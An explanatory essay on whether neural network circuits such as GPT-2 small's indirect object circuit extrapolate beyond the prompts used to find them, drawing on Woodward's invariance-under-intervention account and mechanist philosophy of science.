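# Invariance under intervention, mechanisms, and whether neural network circuits extrapolate

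## What does it mean to say that a circuit extrapolates?

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components and connections that, according to the people who found it, carries out a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for circuits, change individual parts of a trained network and record what happens to the output. Their idea of what counts as an explanation comes partly from the philosophy of science. James Woodward holds that a generalization explains when it stays true under interventions, where an intervention is roughly a change to one variable that can affect the outcome only through that variable. Mechanist philosophers such as Carl Craver explain a phenomenon by the organised parts that produce it.

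Researchers find a circuit by running the network on a limited set of inputs, often a handful of sentence templates with the names swapped. The circuit extrapolates if their claims about it also hold for inputs unlike these.

### A trained network as a causal model

A language model such as GPT-2 small takes in text and gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these scores in a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before, applies a function to it and passes on a new list. Training sets these functions and they stay fixed afterward, so a new input produces new activations but goes through the same functions as every other input.

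Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network of this kind as three equations:

H1 = f1(X)

H2 = f2(H1)

Y = f3(H2)

X is the input, H1 and H2 are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. Nothing in the chain is random, so a given X always leads to the same Y. The chain is a causal model, not just a calculation, because an experimenter can replace one equation and leave the rest unchanged.

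In a toy chain, f1 doubles its input, f2 adds three and f3 squares the result, so an input of 2 gives H1 = 4, H2 = 7 and Y = 49. Replacing the first equation with H1 = 0 changes H2 to 3 and Y to 9. Setting H1 to 10, its value when the input is 5, gives Y = 169, the same output as an input of 5. The outputs match because the later layers in a chain depend on the input only through the earlier ones, so replacing a whole layer's activations with those from another run gives that run's output. Experimenters learn something when they change only part of a layer.

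Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with something uninformative. The crudest form sets the activation to zero. Zero is an arbitrary choice, since later layers may rely on the component's usual value as if it were a constant. Many researchers therefore substitute the component's average over a set of inputs, or its value on an unrelated input.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component's output with the saved version. If the score for "Paris" goes up and the score for "Rome" goes down, that component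 carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. The patch preserves information that the two sentences share, such as that they are in English and ask for a location, whereas setting the component to zero would remove everything it carries. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead pick out the components that track language. Overwriting a component in the Colosseum run tests whether it is necessary for the answer "Rome", while copying it from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient to bring "Rome" back.

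### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one in GPT-2 small that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model is old and tiny by present standards, but the example is unusually complete, and researchers still return to it.

The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in names from a list of 100 English first names and places and objects from a short list of common words. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure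 Off the Activations* (2026), a more recent audit of the same model, puts accuracy at 79.7%. The gap probably comes from the scoring, because "Mary" can score higher than "John" but lower than some third word.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each of its twelve layers has twelve attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position in the text separately. At each position, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and carries information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. Researchers say the head "attends to" those tokens.

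According to Wang and colleagues, the model solves the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. They attribute these three steps to 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Claimed role in the sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
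| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction Heads | 4 | Supply the same information by another route, through "went" |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | At the last word, pass this information on, which steers later heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise her score |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
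| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Contribute little normally, but take over if an experimenter ablates the Name Mover Heads |

The evidence for these roles comes mostly from a refined form of patching. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues wrote a second version with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no answer is correct. They copied a head's activation from the second version into the run on the original prompt, let the change reach only chosen later parts of the network, and measured how much the logit difference fell. Working backwards from the output, they found the Name Mover Heads first, then the heads that influence those, and so on.

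Some of the resulting claims are quite exact. The S-Inhibition Heads carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues could keep or invert each signal separately by patching from prompts with the names exchanged. Let P be 1 when the position signal is original and −1 when it is inverted, and let N be the same for the name signal, with 0 for a random name. The logit difference is then close to 2.31P + 0.99N. With both signals inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so "John" now leads by almost as much as "Mary" normally does.

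To test the whole circuit, they kept its 26 heads and ablated every other head by replacing its activation with its average over the three-name prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the full model's performance on their prompts. They use "faithfulness" to mean how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour on a stated set of inputs.

The circuit did less well on a harsher test. If it contains everything the model uses, then deleting the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network should damage both equally. The damage was about equal when Wang and colleagues deleted heads at random or by group, but when they searched for the worst case, they found deletions that left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original logit difference. They also left the MLPs running and did not analyse them,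 although the model cannot do the task without the later ones. So the best-known circuit is an incomplete account even of the prompts it came from. Many researchers now build circuits out of sparse features, patterns of activation that a second network learns to pick out (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*), but the basic form of the claim has stayed the same.

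### Behavioural fit and circuit explanation

Suppose someone gives GPT-2 small a thousand of these prompts and infers a rule from the inputs and outputs alone. That rule would be a behavioural fit. One possible rule is grammatical and gives the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Another ignores grammar and gives the name that appears only once. The two rules agree on all 15 templates, so more prompts from those templates cannot distinguish between them.

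The two rules give different answers if Mary is mentioned again, say in an extra sentence about the good day she had. The grammatical rule still gives "Mary", but the other rule has no unrepeated name to choose. The circuit's heads respond to repetition, which favours the second rule in a way the behavioural fit can't. This also lets us predict that the model will do worse when a prompt outside the templates has a second "Mary", and Wang and colleagues did find that the model then prefers "John" more often.

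Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in another set of models and another task. For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, they trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or met neither condition, so a model could classify them all correctly by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. The researchers then tested strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order. Some models accepted nearly all of these strings, others rejected nearly all, and a small group relied only on the first bracket. A description fitted only to strings like those in training, however accurate, would have been the same for all three groups.

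Researchers do not necessarily have to look inside a model to find such differences. Li and colleagues could distinguish the bracket models by their behaviour once they had the right strings, though it is hard to know which strings to try. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue for better behavioural tests because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Two negotiators can win the same discount, for example, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They conclude that researchers should vary the environment systematically until the difference shows. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that a sharp division between behavioural and mechanistic study is misleading. Ablation and patching reveal a component's role only through changes in behaviour, and odd failures are often the first clue to how a system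 works. Still, the two kinds of explanation support different inferences, because a behavioural fit summarises what the model did, while a circuit explanation identifies which parts did it and how.

### The claim under examination

To extrapolate a claim is to apply it across a distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs on which people tested the claim and the inputs on which they use it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) create two kinds of shift. In the indirect object task, they put the names into another language, which changes the things the task is about. In a task that asks whether a price lies between two bounds, they replace the dollar sign with a lira sign. The currency is a background condition, meaning that it is not part of the rule for solving the task but the model's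 success may depend on it.

The argument that circuits extrapolate is that a circuit describes the parts of the model that produce its outputs, and those parts are still there when the input changes, so the description should still hold. A behavioural fit only summarises the outputs, which may stop following the summary on new inputs. Wang and colleagues give better prediction of behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as one reason for studying mechanisms. Huang and colleagues report a stronger common assumption, that a model will generalize on a task if and only if it has acquired a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for it.

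Whether circuits extrapolate matters for judging how an AI system will act in untested situations, because a language task allows far too many inputs for behavioural tests to cover. If circuits do extrapolate, studying them could give us reason to trust the system, or to be alarmed by it, in some of the cases nobody has tried. If they don't, a circuit is little assurance beyond the prompts used to find it.

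Whether a circuit extrapolates is a separate question from whether the model answers correctly. If the prompt contains a second "Mary", GPT-2 small may answer "John" even though its heads still do what Wang and colleagues say they do. In that case the circuit has extrapolated despite the model's wrong answer. Conversely, the model may answer a new prompt correctly using heads outside the circuit.

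The functions f1, f2 and f3 are the same for every input, so the full causal model holds on every input. But it holds because it is the network itself, so it explains nothing to anyone who could not already follow the network. A circuit is useful because it omits nearly everything, and whether the omitted parts matter depends on the input. For this reason, Asiaee defines every such score relative to a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) hold in *Position* that ablation and patching support claims about average effects over a set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda, who recommend patching, also state plainly that it does not show how a model behaves outside the prompts the experimenter used.

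*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is more hopeful. It allows that an internal algorithm can be a good guide to unobserved inputs, provided that the network maps those inputs onto the algorithm's variables. For the indirect object circuit, this would mean that an unfamiliar foreign name still activates the Duplicate Token Heads when it appears twice, and that the other 118 heads do not interfere. Wang and colleagues measured 87% with each of those 118 heads frozen at its average over prompts from their own templates, which does not show what the heads would do on other kinds of prompts.

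## What does Woodward mean by invariance under intervention?

Nobody knows exactly where the indirect object circuit stops being a true description of GPT-2 small. Many respectable explanations outside physics also have limits that nobody can state exactly. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each gene in a pair has a one-in-two chance of passing into a particular sperm or egg cell, but a gene variant that causes taillessness in house mice breaks the rule. The political scientist Eric Veblen studied New Hampshire elections between 1960 and 1972 and found that a move from below-average to above-average coverage in the *Manchester Union Leader* went with a 22 percent increase in a candidate's vote, but nobody would expect the same figure in California.

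These cases are a problem for Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, which philosophers long treated as the standard account of explanation. On this model, to explain an event is to deduce it from a law of nature and the particular circumstances. Most philosophers take laws to have no exceptions, so it would follow that neither Mendel nor Veblen explained anything. A popular response is to suppose that behind each rough law is an exceptionless one that includes all the missing conditions. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, objects that this would count far too many generalizations as rough laws. For example, the claim that everyone with a normal brain speaks English with a southern US accent is false, but it too would have no exceptions if the right conditions were added, mainly a childhood among southerners. Nobody thinks it is a rough law of human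 speech.

In Woodward's alternative, an explanation should show what an outcome depends on, so that anyone able to change those factors would know how the outcome would change. A generalization can do that over a limited range and fail outside it.

### The four conditions

Observing that two things vary together is a poor guide to whether one depends on the other. The better test is what would happen in an ideal experiment, and Woodward defines an intervention by the conditions that make an experiment ideal. Let X be the variable to change, Y the outcome, I the process that changes X, and G the generalization under test, according to which changes in X produce changes in Y.

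- M1: I changes the value of X, and the change in X is due entirely to I.
- M2: According to G, this change in X should change Y.
- M3: I changes Y, if at all, only through X. It does not act on Y directly, alter Y's other causes or alter the way those causes work. The same goes for anything that causes I.
- M4: I is not correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those on the route from I through X to Y.

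In a drug trial, X is whether a patient takes the drug, Y is recovery and I is the experimenter's assignment of patients to groups. If patients recover because the assignment itself makes them hopeful, the trial violates M3. If the healthier patients end up in the treatment group, it violates M4. But if the drug works by killing a bacterium, the assignment can be correlated with the bacterium's death without violating M4, because that death is on the causal path from the drug to recovery.

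Woodward's favourite example is a barometer. A fall in air pressure lowers the barometer reading and also brings a storm, so low readings and storms occur together. Lowering the air pressure would not test whether the reading causes the storm, because pressure itself causes storms (M3). Nor would using a machine that pulled the dial down whenever the pressure happened to fall (M4). Woodward instead imagines an experimenter who uses a random number generator to choose a high or low reading, moves the dial there and nails it in place. Storms then occur just as they would have otherwise, whatever the dial shows, and the correlation disappears.

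The 2000 paper matches its two bad ways of moving the barometer to M3 and M2. This cannot be right, because M2 only concerns what G predicts. The error is probably left over from Woodward (1997), *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, which listed three conditions, the second and third of which are now M3 and M4.

A natural process counts as an intervention if it meets the conditions, even when no person is involved. This is how natural experiments work. But the change must make sense. Woodward doubts that anyone has a coherent idea of turning a raven into a trout, so there is no intervention on a variable whose values are trout, kitten and raven.

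In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward adds that an intervention must act as a switch. Once it occurs, X takes its value from the intervention and no longer from its usual causes, as the dial does once the nail is in. He also removes M2 from the definition and uses the term "testing intervention" for an intervention that should change the outcome if the generalization is true.

### What if things had been different?

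Suppose a gas in a rigid container heats up from 300 to 360 kelvin, and its pressure rises from 100 to 120 kilopascals. The explanation uses the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. With V and n fixed, pressure is proportional to temperature, so when the temperature rises by a fifth, the pressure does too. For Hempel, this explains the pressure, because the law and the circumstances show that 120 was to be expected. Woodward thinks the important part is that the same equation also gives the right pressure for cases that did not occur. If the heater had stopped at 330 kelvin, the pressure would have been 110. At 360 kelvin in a container half the size, it would have been 240. He calls questions about such cases what-if-things-had-been-different questions, and holds that an explanation must answer a range of them.

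This requirement excludes an old counterexample to Hempel's account of explanation. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and Mr Jones regularly takes them, so Mr Jones does not get pregnant. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the pills explain nothing, because Mr Jones would not have got pregnant without them either.

Consider the generalization that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 are dimes. To test it by intervention, someone has to put a coin in the pocket. Adding a dime fails M2, because the coin is already a dime and the generalization predicts no change. Adding a penny is a proper test. If we read the generalization as a claim about what the pocket does to coins, it predicts that the penny will become a dime, but the penny stays a penny. The generalization fails under every intervention of this kind, so it can't explain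 why any particular coin in the pocket is a dime. Mentioning one man on one day doesn't disqualify it, because if Clinton's pocket really did turn pennies into dimes, the generalization would be invariant and could explain, however odd it looked as a law.

The coin generalization may still be useful for prediction. If Clinton makes a point of carrying only dimes and someone says that a certain coin is in his pocket, we can reasonably conclude that it is a dime. Woodward calls the statement "if this coin were in Clinton's pocket, it would be a dime" a passive counterfactual when it is about what to believe on learning where the coin is, and an active counterfactual when it is about what would happen to the coin if someone put it there. Similarly, we can use a barometer to predict storms but not to produce them. On Woodward's account, only active counterfactuals matter for explanation, so a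 generalization can be very useful for prediction without explaining anything.

### Background conditions and the domain of invariance

Newton's law of gravitation relates the force between two bodies to their masses and the distance between them:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

The law still holds if someone paints the bodies or moves the whole system somewhere else, or if the stock market crashes. These are changes in background conditions, the circumstances that a generalization does not mention. Moving the bodies further apart, or making one of them heavier, changes the variables in the law.

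Woodward needs this distinction because every generalization continues to hold under some changes in background conditions. The one about Clinton's coins would still hold if the position of Mars, the leadership of China or the air pressure in Paris changed. To count as invariant, a generalization has to continue to hold under interventions on the variables that appear in it. Some genuine laws don't qualify. For example, the law that nothing accelerates from below the speed of light to above it doesn't describe how changing one thing would change another. Woodward denies that such a law can give a causal explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out that interventionists can still accept other kinds of explanation.

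A generalization is invariant only relative to a range of changes, called its domain of invariance. A spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far someone stretches it, but only up to a point, and the relationship also fails if someone heats the spring to a high temperature or cuts it. To count as invariant, a generalization has to hold under some interventions on its variables, though it need not hold under all of them. The spring relationship therefore counts, and so does Veblen's finding about newspapers, provided that some changes in the paper's editorial policy would have changed the vote in the way he described.

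Woodward intends this to be a low bar. Showing that a relationship survived a few interventions establishes that it has a domain of invariance, but not how large that domain is. Most of the work in applying the account to a new case is finding out whether the case falls inside the domain.

Woodward thinks that scientists can explain something with a generalization without knowing exactly where its domain ends, but they must know that the case they are explaining lies inside it. Nineteenth-century physicists gave good explanations of electrical and magnetic phenomena with Maxwell's equations, although they did not know that the equations fail at scales where quantum effects matter. Scientists usually discover the limits of a generalization by trying it on one phenomenon after another. Economists, for example, have found that models of people as rational and self-interested work better for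 firms than for individual consumers, and very badly for explaining why people vote.

Woodward thinks that writing a generalization's limits into it, so that it has no exceptions, would usually add nothing. For example, many physicists expect Einstein's equations for gravity to fail below the Planck length, a distance far smaller than any atom. If they are right, "above the Planck length, Einstein's equations hold" may have no exceptions. But this qualified statement explains the bending of starlight by the sun no better than the equations do alone, because it does not describe what happens below that length. A theory that described what happens there would be a real advance.

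### Degrees of invariance and explanatory depth

Since a domain can be large or small, invariance comes in degrees. The economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated this in 1944 with a car. Tests on a flat, dry road might show very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. This relationship would be enough for driving at a chosen speed, and it holds under interventions on the pedal. But a hill, a headwind or a dirty spark plug would break it, while the engineering principles that govern the engine would still hold.

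It is sometimes easy to say which of two generalizations is more invariant. The van der Waals equation for a mole of gas is:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

Here a reflects the attraction between the gas molecules and b reflects their size. The van der Waals equation holds wherever the ideal gas law does, and also in some conditions where attraction and size matter and the ideal gas law fails. It is therefore more invariant on any reasonable measure.

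Often neither domain contains the other, and then the comparison depends on which changes the researchers care about. The Phillips curve describes a pattern in many Western countries, where unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Robert Lucas argued that a government could not create jobs by raising inflation, or not for long. Unemployment falls only while people mistake a general rise in prices for a change in their favour, and it returns to its old level once they come to expect the inflation. If Lucas is right, the curve fails under the intervention that made it interesting. It would also fail if the whole population had brain surgery, but economists do not count that against it because they are not interested in that change.

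Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use these ideas to say what makes one explanation deeper than another. The deeper explanation relies on the more invariant generalization, so it can answer more questions about what would have happened otherwise. Galileo's law gives the height h in metres from which an object falls in t seconds:

h = 4.9t²

The figure 4.9 in Galileo's law is correct near the surface of the earth but wrong on Mars. Newton's laws make it depend on the planet's mass and radius, so a physicist can work out how long the fall would take if either were different. Newton's laws thus turn background conditions of Galileo's law into variables, which Hitchcock and Woodward think is perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation.

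A long list of successful interventions is not enough by itself. They ask the reader to consider an artificial version of Galileo's law, which for three chosen heights could look like this:

h + (h − 4.9)(h − 19.6)(h − 44.1) = 4.9t²

At 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 metres the extra term is zero, and the formula correctly gives falls of 1, 2 and 3 seconds. For a drop from 10 metres it gives about 18.5 seconds, but the true time is about 1.4. An experimenter who dropped things only from those three heights would never notice the error, and adding more factors of the same kind would make the formula correct at any number of heights. Hitchcock and Woodward don't consider such a formula explanatory at all, because an explanatory generalization has to hold for all values in some neighbourhood of the actual ones, not just at scattered points.

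Whether a relationship is invariant can also depend on how a variable gets its value. Suppose a plant's height depends on the total amounts of water and fertilizer it receives. This relationship may be quite accurate for a gardener who waters every week but useless for one who pours on the whole season's water on the last day. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest replacing total water with a separate variable for each week. Water does cause growth, but total water is too coarse a variable for the relationship to hold when the watering schedule changes.

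They distinguish invariance from scope, the number of systems to which a generalization applies. Suppose one neural circuit is found in animals from snails to humans and another in a single species of snail. Generalizations about the first circuit have far more scope, but those about the second may hold under exactly the same interventions. If so, the two sets explain equally well. A generalization could also explain a great deal about one system and apply to no others.

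Hitchcock and Woodward concede that a deeper theory may be less accurate about a particular case than a rough rule fitted to that case. For example, a biologist's theory of plant growth might cover far more conditions than the gardener's rule and still give a worse estimate for the gardener's own garden.

### Stability

Hitchcock and Woodward treat sensitivity to background conditions as a sign that a generalization has left out a variable. Woodward later gave the topic its own term, and in *Causation in Biology* (2010) he calls a causal relationship stable to the extent that it would still hold under different background conditions. The relationship between being shot through the heart and dying is very stable, because it holds in almost any surroundings. For a very unstable relationship, Woodward uses a kind of case from the philosopher David Lewis, in which a letter of recommendation gets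 someone a job in a new town, where he marries and has children, who eventually die. Without the letter, those children would never have lived, so they would never have died. Their deaths do depend on the letter, but almost any small change along the way would have broken that dependence.

Both are cases of causation. Stability affects how far we can rely on a relationship elsewhere, and like invariance it is a matter of degree. A relationship can have a high degree of one and a low degree of the other. The pedal in Haavelmo's car, for instance, controls the speed across most of its travel, but only on a road like the one in the tests. Changing the currency in Huang and colleagues' pricing task in effect tested stability.

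### Is the account circular?

An intervention on X causes X to change, so Woodward seems to define causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, this circularity is one of two standard complaints against theories that link causation to manipulation. The other is that they make causation depend too much on what humans can do.

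In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to avoid the circularity by starting from free action. They argued that people know from experience what it is like to do one thing and thereby achieve another, so the idea of bringing something about does not presuppose the idea of a cause. But a free action can be a bad experiment. Someone might watch the air pressure and freely choose to set the barometer to match. The reading and the storm would stay correlated, although the reading does not cause the storm. To exclude this case, Menzies and Price would have to require that the action be independent of the storm's other causes, which would put causation back in the definition.

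Woodward accepts that he cannot define causation in non-causal terms, but he denies that his account is viciously circular. To decide whether something is an intervention on X with respect to Y, an experimenter needs to know that it changes X and how it is related to the other causes of Y, but not whether X causes Y. Under M3, any effect that I has on Y must go through X. The nailed barometer meets this condition even though its dial has no effect on storms. Woodward adds that people sometimes discover causal relationships by experiment, so there must be some way to recognise a good experiment without knowing its result beforehand.

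This seems a sufficient answer to the charge of circularity, but, as Woodward himself says, testing some causal claims requires assuming that others are true. For example, the barometer experiment can show whether the barometer affects the weather only if the random number generator has no connection with the weather.

An anonymous referee of the 2000 paper raised a related worry, that intervening on X is a good way to find out whether X causes Y but is not what causation is. Woodward replied that nobody has an adequate independent account of what else causation could be. Wesley Salmon, for example, identified causation with physical processes that transfer energy and momentum, but did not explain why experiments should be a good way to discover such processes.

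### How much has to vary?

Woodward borrows an example from the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan to show why the choice of intervention matters. In one model of four variables, X1 affects X3, X2 affects X4, and X3 and X4 affect each other. In a rival model, X1 and X2 each affect both X3 and X4, which have no effect on one another. With suitable coefficients, the two models imply the same statistical relationships among the variables and the same results from changing X1 or X2. Only an intervention on X3 or X4 distinguishes them. If someone changes X3, then X4 changes according to the first model and stays the same according to the rival.

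In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality* (2003), the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright complained that people treat invariance under intervention as the mark of a correct causal claim without precisely defining "invariance" or "intervention". She gave two groups of exact definitions and proved, for each, that invariance picks out the correct claims. The proofs assume, among other things, that the system can vary in enough ways. For deterministic systems of linear equations, roughly speaking, one can conclude that an equation that holds lists the true causes only if it continues to hold under interventions on every variable on its right-hand side.

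Intervening on only some of an equation's variables is not enough to test it. Suppose that A causes both B and Y, with B = 2A and Y = 3A, and that B has no effect on Y. Then the equation Y = A + B holds under every intervention on A, because B changes with A, but it fails under interventions on B. If A is 1 and B is set to 10, the equation gives 11, while Y is still 3. A careless reader could accept this equation under Woodward's minimal standard, since it holds under some interventions on its variables. In *Making Things Happen*, he guards against this by counting X as a direct cause of Y only if Y changes under an intervention on X while further interventions hold all the other variables fixed.

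That may be a demanding requirement for a real system. Cartwright has argued elsewhere that causes often can't vary separately. In her example of a carburettor, the shape of one chamber helps to fix several of the relationships that govern fuel flow, so nobody can alter one of them by reshaping the chamber without affecting the others. Woodward's 1997 paper had proposed as a natural condition that each coefficient in a correct system of equations should be changeable without disturbing the others. He did not claim that real biological systems would meet it.

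## What do mechanist philosophers count as a mechanism and its parts?

Woodward's account relates one variable to another, whatever lies between them. Haavelmo's rule about the gas pedal and the car's speed is a good generalization, and someone can use it without knowing that the car has an engine. Mechanist philosophers want to know what connects the variables, which in this case is the engine. Most of them study biology, where people who ask how something works usually expect to hear about its parts and what they do.

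### Entities, activities and organisation

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives one of the most widely cited definitions. A mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from starting (set-up) conditions to finishing (termination) conditions. Entities are things, such as molecules or cells, and activities are what they do, such as binding, bending or opening. Organisation includes where the entities are, which way they face, and the order, speed and duration of the activities.

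Mechanist philosophers include activities in mechanisms because a list of things and their properties does not show how one state turns into the next. We could not know that aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches without knowing that it relieves them. In a mechanism diagram such as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and an arrow that nobody can explain is a gap in the explanation.

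A description with gaps like this is a mechanism sketch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver counts even Hodgkin and Huxley's well-known model of the nerve impulse as a sketch, because it gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecular mechanisms involved. The indirect object circuit is also a sketch by this standard, since Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running without analysing them.

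### Chemical transmission between neurons

The main example in the 2000 paper is how one neuron, or nerve cell, signals to another. When an electrical signal reaches the end of the first neuron, the neuron releases molecules called neurotransmitters. These diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second neuron, where they set off an electrical change. Machamer and colleagues describe in detail the earliest stage, in which the voltage at the end of the first neuron changes.

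At rest, the inside of the neuron is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. Positively charged sodium ions can enter through channels, which are proteins in the membrane. Part of each protein is a corkscrew with positive charges spaced evenly along it. When the signal arrives, the voltage change pushes these charges outward and the corkscrew rotates, opening a pore. The protein then bends, and hairpin-shaped sections of it move into the pore, where their own pattern of charges lets sodium through more readily than other ions. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage inside to about +50 millivolts, which is the mechanism's termination condition.

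The set-up conditions include the shape and position of the channel, the sodium concentration on each side of the membrane, the temperature, the acidity and whether any drug is acting on the channel. Textbooks leave out many of these for simplicity.

### What "regular" promises about new circumstances

Machamer and colleagues call a mechanism regular if it works in the same way under the same conditions, always or most of the time. So if a signal opens the channels today, a similar signal should open them tomorrow, provided that the temperature, acidity and other conditions are the same. The definition doesn't determine what will happen in a much colder neuron.

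Their claims about what would have happened otherwise have a similar condition. In one example, changing a single letter of a DNA sequence would produce a protein that binds more tightly, if the machinery for making proteins operated as usual. The philosopher Daniel Steel has examined at length whether it would operate as usual somewhere else.

Still, the set-up conditions are useful in new cases. If we know that sodium has to pass through a pore, we can predict that a drug that plugs the pore will stop the signal, even if nobody has tried it. We also know what to look for in a neuron from an unfamiliar animal. But this only helps with conditions that somebody has thought to list.

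A description of a mechanism also doesn't show how widely the mechanism occurs. In most organisms, cells copy DNA into RNA and use the RNA to build proteins. Some viruses have no DNA and build proteins straight from RNA, while retroviruses copy their RNA into DNA first. Machamer and colleagues point out that all three descriptions are equally abstract, although the first covers nearly all life and the others cover only certain viruses. Biologists had to study the viruses to find these exceptions.

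If a prediction from a mechanism fails, and not because of an experimental mistake, they allow that the scientist may have been wrong about the set-up conditions, one stage of the mechanism or all of it. This is reasonable, but it could make a circuit too easy to defend. Suppose the Duplicate Token Heads stay inactive on prompts with foreign names. A researcher could reply that the set-up conditions were not met and the circuit is fine. That reply is convincing only if somebody stated the conditions before the test.

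### Craver's test for a working part

An account of a mechanism can make sense and still be false. In 1954 James Watson suggested that RNA contains holes of different shapes, into which amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, fit in the right order. The idea had entities, activities and organisation, and it agreed with the evidence at the time. Biologists then found that the RNA where cells build proteins is very similar even in species with very different DNA, so it was unlikely to have enough differently shaped holes to make all the different proteins of those species.

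A mechanist therefore needs some way to tell a thing's working parts from whatever else is inside it. Craver calls the relation between a mechanism and a working part constitutive relevance, and in 2007 he proposed a test for it, mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate the test with a tiny roundworm that backs away when someone taps its head. One of its neurons is called ALML. To show that the firing of ALML is part of the mechanism for backing away, it is enough to show that:

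- ALML is a part of the worm;
- in the conditions relevant to the explanation, some change to its firing changes the worm's backing away;
- in those conditions, some change to the worm's backing away changes the firing of ALML.

An experimenter can disable or stimulate the neuron and watch the worm, then tap the worm's head and record from the neuron. If neither kind of manipulation has any effect, Craver counts the neuron as irrelevant. If only one does, the test is inconclusive.

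One of the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small, which pass on information about the repeated name, passes both halves of the test. The whole is the model's practice of completing a prompt with the unrepeated name. Wang and colleagues' patching covers the half that changes the part, since replacing the head's activation with one from a three-name prompt lowered the logit difference. The same experiment supports the other half, which requires the head to do something different when the prompt repeats a name than when no name repeats. If the head did the same thing in both cases, replacing its activation would have changed nothing.

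But the second and third conditions refer to "the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", which here are prompts from 15 templates. They also require only that some change has an effect. The test therefore shows that the head is a working part of what the model does on those prompts. Another head might fail both halves of the test there and still matter on other kinds of prompts. A head can also seem unimportant because other heads compensate when an experimenter ablates it.

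Craver and colleagues add that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some behaviour, and that there is no such thing as the mechanism of the worm. Similarly, the 26 heads are a circuit for one task, not the circuit of GPT-2 small. How far the circuit should extrapolate therefore depends partly on how broadly researchers describe the task. If the task is completing English sentences from a few templates, failing on French sentences does not count against the circuit.

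### Woodward's account of a mechanism

The 2000 definition depends heavily on the word "produce". Barometers regularly fall before storms without producing them, so a mechanist has to say what makes one regular change productive and another not. Machamer and colleagues decline to give a general answer, but they list four kinds of activity at which explanations in molecular biology usually stop: mechanical, electro-chemical, energetic and electro-magnetic.

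Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, gives a counterexample from the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes enzymes to digest the sugar lactose when lactose is present. Without lactose, a repressor protein sits on the DNA and blocks the genes for these enzymes. When lactose arrives, a substance formed from it binds to the repressor and disables it. Lactose therefore works by removing an obstacle, with no obvious transfer of energy from it to the making of the enzymes. Each step may fit the list of activities, but the overall relationship between lactose and the enzymes does not. Yet that relationship continues to hold when someone intervenes to add or remove lactose, which on Woodward's view makes it productive.

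This version is easier to apply to a neural network, where an attention head only does arithmetic and doesn't bind or bend anything. Machamer and colleagues limited their claims to molecular biology and neurobiology, and left open whether their analysis fits cognitive mechanisms.

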